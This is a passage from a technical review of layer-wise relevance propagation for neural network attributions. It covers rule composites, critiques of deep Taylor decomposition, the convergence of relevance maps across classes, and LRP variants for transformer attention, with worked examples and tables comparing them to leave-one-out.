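Some differences in implementation have no bearing on how a network works, and users can remove them before computing scores. The most common case is batch normalization. In a trained network, this layer subtracts a fixed average μ from each value, multiplies by a fixed factor s and adds a fixed shift d. If it follows a layer that computes w·x + b, one layer can do the work of both:

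w′ = s·w and b′ = s(b − μ) + d

Merging the layers leaves the output unchanged but can change the relevance scores. Suppose the example neuron feeds a batch normalization layer with μ = −1, s = ½ and d = 0, so the final output is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If LRP-γ with γ = 1 is applied to the two layers separately, the features receive scores of 0.75 and −0.25. The merged layer has weights (1.5, −0.5) and a bias of 0.5, and the scores become 1 and −0.33. The order stays the same here because both features feed the same neuron. Features that feed different neurons can change order, since merging alters how much relevance each neuron passes on.

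Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, extended this kind of rewriting, which they call canonization, to more complicated networks. In DenseNets, batch normalization comes before a ReLU, so they first swap the two by giving the ReLU a different threshold, then merge the normalization with the next layer. They tested the effect by blurring image regions in order of relevance and measuring the average fall in the class score, where higher is better. The two sets of rules in the table are ε+, which combines LRP-ε and z+, and one based on the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1:

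| Network | ε+, original | ε+, rewritten | α = 2, β = 1, original | α = 2, β = 1, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Rewriting the network helped most for DenseNet and made no difference for ResNet. For EfficientNet, it improved the results of one set of rules and made those of the other much worse, so it is worth testing on each network. It also doesn't restore implementation invariance in general. The two networks from Sundararajan and colleagues still get different scores from LRP-γ, because they have no batch normalization to merge.

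### Composite rule sets

A composite is a set of LRP rules that assigns a rule to each type or group of layers. For image classifiers, Samek and colleagues recommend roughly the following:

- Merge batch normalization into neighbouring layers first.
- Use LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output and perhaps the last convolutional layers.
- Use LRP-γ or the αβ rule for the remaining convolutional layers.
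- Use the zB rule for a first layer that receives pixels, and w² if the inputs have no fixed limits.
- In max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, give all the relevance to that value. Treat average pooling as a layer with equal positive weights.

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs also multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. For a gate of 0.25 and a signal of 4, the product is 1. Gradient × input assigns 1 to each, so it counts the output twice. LRP users can split the relevance equally, split it in proportion to the two values (about 0.06 and 0.94), or give all of it to the signal. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly worked best on standard LSTMs, in simulations and on text. Attention layers in transformers need additional rules.

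These recommendations don't apply to every network. Samek and colleagues note that z+ is not selective enough about relevant pixels in typical image classifiers, yet it worked very well in a network that answers questions about images. They also cite a convolutional text classifier for which LRP-ε alone was a good choice. Composites are justified partly by such experience and partly by deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that derives several of the rules from approximations at single neurons.

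Setting up a composite for a new architecture can take considerable work. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) point out in *Always Keep Your Promises* that LxT, a library for applying LRP to transformers, needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Their software, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication rather than to whole layers. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92 per cent of the 31,465 steps in the computations of 15 architectures.

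This approach saves programming but makes the scores depend on how the programmer wrote the calculation. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Bach and colleagues had used this kind of split as a bad example. If a, b and c are 3, −2 and 1, and the sum a + b + c has a relevance of 2, adding a and b first gives scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so c ranks first. Adding b and c first gives scores of about 1.5, 0.33 and 0.17, so a ranks first.

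### Choosing rules by a score

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer a design choice that users should justify. Many users justify their choice by trying several rules and keeping the one that scores best on some quality measure, but the result depends on the measure. Pahde and colleagues divided a VGG-13 image classifier into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, with and without rewriting the network, which gave 2,592 settings in all. Different settings scored best on faithfulness, localisation (how much relevance falls on the object) and complexity (how concentrated the relevance is), although a high γ in the layers nearest the input improved scores on all three.

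A more serious problem arises when researchers choose a rule by one measure and then use the same measure as evidence that the rule is good. In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the rules for each layer of VGG-16 on 64 images, aiming for high scores on faithfulness, sparseness and stability under small changes to the input. They reported that the tuned αβ rule did better on these same measures than untuned LRP-0 and IG. This comparison shows that the search worked, but it can't show that the maps are better in any other respect.

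The faithfulness figures also have problems. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but report 1.46 for the tuned αβ rule. Because of the absolute value, reversing the sign of every relevance score would give the same faithfulness. The tuned LRP-ε scored 0.058, lower than LRP-0 at 0.086, even though LRP-0 is the same rule with ε set to zero.

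Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also selected rules by a faithfulness score. Their networks identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. To score a ranking, they masked genes one after another and measured the area under the curve of the network's output. They did this once from the least relevant gene upwards and once from the most relevant downwards, and subtracted the second area from the first. Higher is better:

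| Method | C2S (Pythia-410M) | C2S (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, AH rule for attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rule for attention | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| IG | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They chose LRP over the other methods because of these scores, then used the same measure to choose the better attention rule for each network. Taking the higher of two scores tends to overstate a method's performance, but that can't explain LRP's lead, since even its weaker rule beat IG on all three networks. The margin was small on the Pythia network (1.198 against 1.160).

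Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on this score. Without using the networks' predictions, they compiled lists of genes known to mark each cell type, and LRP ranked these genes near the top more often than expected by chance. In a second task, the network predicted how a cell responds when a gene is altered. When they removed the input describing the alteration, the change in the predictions correlated with that input's relevance (absolute rank correlation 0.814).

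A user can make this separation deliberately by choosing the rules with one measure on some of the inputs, then testing them with a different kind of measure on the rest. Artificial data with known answers are useful for the test. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compares four rules in this way, using the same trained model and test graphs so that any difference in the scores comes from the rules.

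It also helps to check how much the choice of rule changes the ranking. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced AttnLRP with the AH rule in part of the second network, the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 for relevance across all cells. If the second figure describes a ranking of all 128 genes in their data, it corresponds to a typical shift of about 12 places. A shift of that size would have little effect on which genes fall in the top half, but it could change most of a top-ten list.

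## Whether Taylor expansion justifies the relevance rules

If users choose propagation rules by a quality score, their rankings depend on which score they pick. A theory that derived the rules would give users a reason to prefer one before measuring anything. The best-known attempt is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* because the choice among LRP rules had been mostly heuristic. Later reviews cited the theory as a reason to trust LRP.

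### From a root point to a rule

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at one point. Montavon and colleagues expand at a root point x̃, where the output is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term is the score of one feature. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The root point resembles the baseline in IG, but the method searches for it near the input.

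Expanding a whole network this way is difficult for three reasons, which Sixt and Landgraf (2022) collect from the method's proponents in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The search for a root is slow and can fail. A root may also differ from the photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and so explain nothing to them. A deep network's gradient is noisy even where the network's output is accurate.

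Deep Taylor decomposition therefore divides the problem into small ones. It expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, as a function of that neuron's inputs, and a single neuron's roots are easy to find. Suppose a ReLU neuron has inputs aᵢ, weights wᵢ and a positive output z = Σaᵢwᵢ + b, and its relevance equals z. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Move from the inputs a in some direction v, to a − t·v.
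2. The output reaches zero when t = z / Σwₖvₖ. That point is the root.
3. Input i has changed by t·vᵢ and has slope wᵢ, so its term in the expansion is z · wᵢvᵢ / Σwₖvₖ.

The search direction v therefore determines the rule. Setting v equal to the weights leads to the nearest root and gives shares proportional to wᵢ², which is the w² rule. For the z+ rule, vᵢ is aᵢ where the weight is positive and zero elsewhere, so the shares are proportional to the positive contributions.

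The table applies this to the example neuron from the previous section, with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1), no bias and an output of 1:

| Rule | Search direction | Root | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (3, −1) | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9, 0.1 |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (0.67, 2) | 1, 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5, −0.5 |
| LRP-0 | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 3, −2 |

Montavon and colleagues use the w² rule when inputs can take any value. After a ReLU, activations can't be negative, so the nearest root may be an impossible input. For example, with inputs (0.1, 2), weights (1, 1) and zero bias, the nearest root is (−0.95, 0.95). The z+ rule searches for a root by lowering only the inputs that have positive weights, and never below zero. This search always finds a root if the bias is zero or negative, and *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* also makes that a condition of the rule. For existing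 networks with positive biases, Montavon and colleagues let the bias absorb a share of the relevance.

Both rules conserve relevance and never make it negative, as long as the output being explained is positive. Montavon and colleagues require both properties, and describe the second as an assumption that no pixel contradicts the presence of the object. They acknowledge that these properties don't determine the scores. Spreading the output equally over all pixels or giving it all to the first pixel would satisfy both.

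### Extending the rule to many layers

In a deep network, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends on the layers above and on neighbouring neurons. Montavon and colleagues treat this factor as a constant because they expect it to depend only weakly on the inputs to the layer. The relevance then has the same form as a single ReLU neuron, so the same derivation applies at each layer without searching for roots.

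This approximation can be poor. Suppose a network's output is ReLU(a − b), where a and b are activations in the layer below. The z+ rule passes all the relevance to a, so the relevance of a is a − b, which is a times (1 − b/a). If b is 1, the factor 1 − b/a is 0.5 at a = 2 but 0.09 at a = 1.1. The relevance has its root at a = 1, but a constant factor would put the root at a = 0.

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on images of two handwritten digits, one of which the network had to detect. Most of the relevance fell on the correct digit or, in the photographs, on parts such as a cat's head and a motorbike's wheels. Expanding the whole digit network at once lost much of the total relevance, while expanding it layer by layer conserved it. Conservation follows from the rules, so it isn't independent evidence for them. The relevance maps are better evidence, but they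 show only that relevance falls on the object, not that it would move if the user asked about another class.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial by proponents of the theory, claims only that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition in some cases. The derivation covers the z+ rule, for example, but not the αβ rule in general.

### Where the derivation breaks down

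As with gradient × input, the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only within one linear region, so the root has to lie in the input's region or on its boundary, with the slope taken from the input's side. Montavon and colleagues wanted biases of zero or below so that the origin would always be a root. The small network from earlier sections, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), meets this condition and returns 0 at the origin. But its gradient there is (0, 0), so expanding at the origin gives both features a score of zero and accounts for none of the output of 1 at the input (3, 1).

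Working layer by layer makes roots easier to calculate, but Sixt and Landgraf prove that it does not relax this requirement. The root for each layer must stay within the linear region of the part of the network from that layer to the output. For ReLU(a − b) with b = 1, that region ends at a = 1, so the root at a = 0 is outside it.

They then consider roots that do stay in the correct region. Suppose each root remains fixed when the input changes slightly. A hidden neuron's relevance is its slope times a − ã, where ã is the root, so the relevance changes with a at exactly that slope. Expanding the layer below multiplies the slope by the weights, as in the chain rule. At the input, the scores are

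∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

which is gradient × input if the root is zero. Using one fixed root per linear region would be a natural way to save computation, but it brings back the noisy gradient that the method was meant to avoid.

If the root moves with the input, the result also depends on how fast the root moves. For a single activation, the slope passed down is multiplied by 1 minus that rate. The theory sets no limit on the rate, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

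Even for one neuron, a user can give input i any share pᵢ by setting vᵢ = pᵢ/wᵢ, provided the weight isn't zero and the shares add up to 1. For the example neuron, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to a root at about (0.93, 2.8). The neuron's output is zero there and both inputs are positive, so the root looks as legitimate as those in the table. Yet with this root, the second input ranks first and has positive relevance, although it lowers the output.

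Requiring the nearest possible root would remove this freedom, but it would not lead to the z+ rule. In the table, the w² root is closer to the input than the z+ root (0.316 versus 0.333), and neither contains a negative activation. Finding the nearest permitted root can be difficult, so Montavon and colleagues search along a restricted line, which makes the z+ rule partly a matter of convenience.

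In practice, the standard rules come from a few simple directions rather than arbitrary roots, but the theory gives no reason to prefer those directions. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview by Montavon and co-authors that advises users to inspect the network's layers and ask people which explanation they understand best. Maps chosen this way may be readable and still misrepresent the network.

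Replacing ReLUs with smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between linear regions. However, Sixt and Landgraf show that each expansion then introduces derivatives of a higher order, and it isn't clear how these behave over many layers.

### Testing the roots

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the standard rules put their roots. Their network had three layers, ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at each root. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region, so the test can overcount valid roots.

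If the theory held, every root would pass, but LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z+ all scored below 100 per cent. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.70 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. For 13.85 per cent of the roots, the network's output was exactly the same as for the original input, so moving to the root removed nothing that affected the output.

One random network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often roots fail in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, where the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) tries to select better roots, in response to the finding that they can leave the linear region. Keeping roots in the region would make each expansion valid, but such a method still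 has to justify how its roots move, since fixed roots lead back to the gradient.

### Why different classes can get the same map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had earlier found, in *When Explanations Lie*, that the z+ rule can produce almost the same relevance map whichever class the user asks about. This happens because the rule does not allow negative relevance.

Consider two neurons in each layer. At every step down, the first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second passes on 0.4 and 0.6. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B with all of it on the second. The table shows how much each class has on the first neuron after a number of steps:

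| Steps down | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

After one step, the neurons still rank in opposite orders for the two classes, but after two steps the first neuron ranks higher for both. Each step averages the relevance with positive weights, which shrinks the difference between the classes to 30 per cent of its previous size.

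The shares in each layer form a non-negative matrix, and applying the product of these matrices to the relevance at the output gives the map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. Any starting relevance then produces the same map, apart from its scale and possibly its sign. Users normally rescale maps before viewing them, which removes the difference in scale.

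The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix keeps the columns inside that cone, and the cone narrows at each step. The theorem excludes matrix sequences whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, because relevance can then stay on separate paths. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutions mix relevance only between nearby locations, so their products converge more slowly across the whole image.

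Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passed on shares of 1.5 and −0.5 and the second passed on −0.2 and 1.2, the difference between the classes would grow by a factor of 1.7 at every step. LRP-0 allows such shares. It is a form of gradient × input, so it doesn't converge to one map.

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small image classifier. For one photograph, VGG-16's z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled from 0 to 1, had an L1 distance of only 0.000371, so the ranking could hardly explain why the network preferred one animal over the other. The αβ rule also converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1. Raising both values far enough prevented convergence but made the maps noisy. Of the tested methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and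 a version without this mixing did converge.

The same mechanism makes a map insensitive to changes in the later layers, since those changes only alter the relevance that the early layers start from. The map can still follow the input closely, because the activations in the early layers determine how that relevance is divided.

### The dispute over visual question answering

Arras and co-authors defended the z+ rule by testing it on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as what colour a particular cube is. They knew which objects each question referred to and found that the relevance fell on those objects. They suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

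Sixt and Landgraf reproduced the experiment with a network that answered 93.47 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 93.3 per cent in the original. For 1,000 cases they compared three z+ maps: one for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type, and one for the correct answer to a different question. The map looked the same when they changed the answer, but the relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question.

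The architecture explains this difference. The network divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, forms every pair of grid locations and attaches a representation of the question to each pair. The image and question components learn to work together during training, so locations that match the question tend to have stronger activations. The z+ rule follows these activations, so its map highlights the right object even though it contains almost no information about which answer the user selected.

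The defence and the criticism are therefore both correct, because the z+ rule can locate the relevant objects but doesn't explain the answer. If someone retrained only the final layers to report spheres instead of cubes, the map would stay almost the same. A benchmark that uses only correct answers can't reveal this, because the question and its answer always change together.

### How far composites help

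Composites reduce the problem by allowing negative relevance near the output. Kohlbrenner and co-authors used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers, and their maps changed with the class being explained.

Sixt and Landgraf accept this improvement but find that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 output, the upper layers can raise or lower the relevance of each of 64 areas, while the z+ rule largely fixes the pattern within each area. The ranking of the areas may then reflect the class even where the ranking of neighbouring pixels does not. However, the areas overlap in a real network, and Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence with a composite on ResNet-50. Ranking individual pixels calls for more caution than ranking regions.

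Sarpong and Commey describe composites as more faithful in practice than any single rule. Their argument is based on test results and does not depend on the Taylor derivation.

### A game as another foundation

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives LRP rules without Taylor expansion. It represents the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. When a path crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A feature's score comes from the weighted paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus those that reach it on the other's.

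The z+ rule is the simplest case because it uses only positive contributions, so it amounts to a random walk from the output back to the inputs. From a neuron with positive contributions of 3 and 1, the walk goes to the first input with probability ¾ and to the second with probability ¼. If there are no biases, a feature's relevance is the output times the probability that the walk ends at that feature.

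The paper proves that one version of the game yields the gradient of a ReLU network and another yields the whole αβ family. In both, the scores come from an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the second version, a term that rewards spreading the choices more evenly makes the players select inputs in proportion to their contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition had left the αβ rule without a full justification, and this result provides one.

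The game also records the paths that relevance takes through a network, which the final map discards. Two networks can therefore produce similar maps through different paths. The distance between path distributions distinguished trained networks from ones with randomized weights, even when their maps looked alike. Changing the players' strategies also produced new rules, and on the image classifier ViT-B/16, a modified αβ rule located objects better than all the methods it was compared with.

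This account gives the αβ scores a precise meaning, but the user still has to choose the game and the values of α and β, because the gradient and every member of the αβ family are equilibrium results. These include the z+ rule, which produces the same map for a cat and a dog. A proof of equilibrium also doesn't establish how the output changes when someone removes a feature.

### Rules without a derivation

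A propagation rule can be useful even if no theory derives it. LRP-ε began as a numerical fix, yet it performed very well when *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compared four rules on artificial graphs with planted signals. Where the signal followed a clear structure, the results were:

| Measure | LRP-ε and LRP-γ | αβ and z+ |
|---|---|---|
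| Share of cases with a true node ranked first | 1.0 | about 0.60–0.64 |
| Share of relevance on true nodes | about 0.93–0.98 | about 0.55–0.67 |

The models classified these graphs almost perfectly, so poor predictions can't explain the difference. All four rules had trouble with sparse, isolated signals, on which the models were also less accurate (about 0.80). The z+ rule, which has the most complete Taylor derivation of the four, was one of the two weaker rules here.

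The best rule also depends on the type of network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* cites work in which LRP-ε suits language models better than convolutional image networks. Evidence for a rule therefore counts most when it comes from a similar architecture and addresses the same question. If a relevance map highlights the right object, that supports using the map to locate objects. Using it to explain why the network chose one class over another requires evidence that the ranking changes with the class. A user can start by computing relevance scores for each of the network's two highest-scoring classes. If the top features are nearly the same for both, the user should describe them as features the network responds to, not as reasons for choosing one class over the other.

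## Attributing the outputs of transformers to their input tokens

The LRP rules in the last two sections mostly split relevance according to weights that stay the same for every input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also compute some of their weights from the input, and the standard rules don't cover that case. IG is difficult to apply to text for a different reason, because words have no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for pictures.

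### From text to numbers

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In BERT-base, a model from 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text. A model that writes text uses the numbers at the last position to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. An attribution usually explains one of these logits or the difference between two.

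A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a small ordinary network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. For attention, the model computes three lists of numbers from the current contents of each position: a query, a key and a value. Position j then gathers information from the positions i as follows:

1. Multiply the query of j by the key of i, number by number, add up the products and divide by a constant. The result is the attention logit Zⱼᵢ.
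2. Apply softmax, Aⱼᵢ = exp(Zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Zⱼₖ). This turns the logits into positive attention weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the values with these weights, Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ.

Layer normalization keeps the numbers at each position within a steady range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so (3, 1) and (30, 10) both become (1, −1).

### One score per token

Gradient × input, IG and LRP score every number in an embedding, so a token in BERT-base gets 768 scores. To rank tokens, a user has to combine them, either by adding them up or by taking their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. The choice can reverse the order:

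| Token | Scores | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3 | 0 | 4.24 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The sum preserves completeness and the sign of a token's influence. It also suits the question of what happens when the whole token is removed. In a linear model with a zero baseline, removing token A does not change the output because the effects of its two numbers cancel. The norm ignores this cancellation, and its ranking does not distinguish tokens that lower the output from tokens that raise it.

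For gradient × input, the norm depends on the choice of coordinates. An embedding of (1, 1) with a gradient of (1, −1) gives scores of 1 and −1, whose norm is 1.41. Suppose all embeddings are rotated clockwise by 45 degrees and the first layer rotates them back. The model's outputs stay the same, but the embedding is now (1.41, 0) and the gradient is (0, −1.41), so both scores are zero and so is their norm. The sum of the scores is zero in both versions.

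A norm has a clearer meaning when it measures the gradient alone. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the norm of a token's gradient is the greatest effect, per unit of distance, that a very small change to the token's embedding can have on the output. It does not measure the effect of removing the token.

### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Gradient × input fails at layer normalization. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores add up to the output because the output scales with the input. Scaling the input to layer normalization leaves its output unchanged, so by the same argument Σxᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0, and the scores add up to zero however large the output is. In practice the sum is only close to zero, because software adds a tiny constant to the divisor. For the input (3, 1), the first normalized number is 1 and stays at 1 as long as the first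 input is larger than the second, so its derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero, and so are both scores.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) name layer normalization and attention as the main reasons gradients explain transformers unreliably. Their method, now known as CP-LRP, "detaches" parts of the calculation, so the backward pass treats them as constants. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first normalized number in the example is (x₁ − x₂)/2. The inputs then receive 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1 as they should.

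CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as constants. The averaging in step 3 then becomes an ordinary linear layer with the values as its inputs, and the LRP-0 rule applies. Number p in the value of token i receives

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ),

where R stands for relevance. The attention weights, queries and keys receive none. Giving no relevance to the gates of an LSTM is a similar choice.

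Published results for CP-LRP depend partly on the implementation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and not in the MLPs, where LRP normally passes the relevance of each activation function's output unchanged to its input.

### AttnLRP: including the attention weights

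CP-LRP cannot credit a token for attracting or diverting attention. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, consider this unfaithful, since the attention weights decide which values reach the output. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

It then passes the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax:

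R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ · (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ · Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ))

Finally, it divides the relevance of each attention logit among the products that sum to the logit, in proportion to their values, and splits each product's share equally between the query and the key. A small stabilizer prevents division by zero in the product rules.

Achtibat and colleagues derive these rules with deep Taylor decomposition, so choosing a different root could have led to different rules. They report that the rules gave more faithful explanations than alternative methods did in experiments on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 and on image transformers.

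A small example shows what the extra steps add. Suppose one position attends to two tokens with scalar values 2 and 6. The attention logits are ln 3 and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 6 = 3.

| Method | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | −3 | 1 |

Masking the first token sends all the attention to the second and raises the output to 6, so the first token lowers the output. CP-LRP doesn't show this effect because it gives both tokens the same score. In AttnLRP, each token receives 0.75 through its value. The first token's logit receives −0.41, split equally between that token's key and the query. AttnLRP therefore ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out by signed score, but it gives the first token a positive score, and the two methods rank the tokens differently by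 absolute score.

The AttnLRP scores, including −0.21 for the query, add up to only 1.09 of the output of 3. The constant term in the softmax's Taylor expansion absorbs the rest. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance, which is true of the product rules but not always of the softmax rule.

One argument for CP-LRP is that AttnLRP loses relevance when attention is saturated. With attention logits of 10 and 0, almost all the weight falls on the first token, and small changes in the logits barely affect it. AttnLRP still assigns half of the relevance to the attention weights, where nearly all of it is lost. Tokens that influence the output through a saturated attention block can therefore rank below tokens that influence it through other routes.

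You et al. give two further reasons for bypassing the softmax. First, equal attention logits produce equal positive weights, and LRP distributes relevance through these weights even though they may be a default rather than a response to anything in the text. Second, when the logits are large but similar, removing a token can have a much greater effect than one would estimate from the slopes at the current logits.

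Both methods also handle word order incompletely. Transformers need a separate signal for each token's position, called a positional encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers give this signal no relevance of its own, which breaks conservation. A word that matters mainly because it comes first in a sentence could therefore score too low.

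### When bracketing changes the ranking

The equal split has the awkward consequence that, when three numbers are multiplied, their relevance depends on which two are multiplied first. You et al. give the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 a relevance of 24. If the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the last factor receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), the first factor receives 12.

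| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The top feature changes although the function, its gradients and its output stay the same. AttnLRP is therefore not implementation invariant.

Attention without a softmax is a product of queries, keys and values, so programmers can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and tested them on handwritten digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while IG and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both. Yet IG had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07 for the two versions.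 Implementation invariance alone evidently doesn't make scores match the effects of removing inputs.

A standard transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment shows that the rule can depend on the order of multiplication, but it doesn't measure how much this affects rankings in ordinary language models.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

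You and colleagues then compared the methods on versions of BERT-base trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The SST dataset contains single sentences and IMDB contains longer reviews. For the leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and measured the change in the logit of the predicted class.

The table gives the average Pearson correlation with these scores. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks, so a few tokens with extreme scores can dominate it. The deletion gap compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

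| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, while AttnLRP has a slightly larger deletion gap. You et al. describe CP-LRP as worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion tests, in line with the original AttnLRP results, but CP-LRP does better on these tests in their own IMDB results. On IMDB, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is only 0.01 higher than AttnLRP's.

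Leave-one-out has a smaller deletion gap than either LRP method, and on IMDB the difference is large. Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing one word at a time, while the deletion gap measures the effect of removing several. Redundant words, such as "dreadful" and "awful" in the same review, can get low leave-one-out scores even if removing both would change the prediction. A user interested in the effect of deleting single words has reason to prefer CP-LRP on short sentences like those in SST. The correlations don't show which method is better for finding a group of words that matter together.

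The correlations near zero also need some caution. You et al. divide the scores for each text by their total before comparing them. If the total is negative, as it can be for IG, this reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation. Such reversals in some texts could lower the average correlation.

To locate the error, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers only. The correlations with leave-one-out were:

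| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

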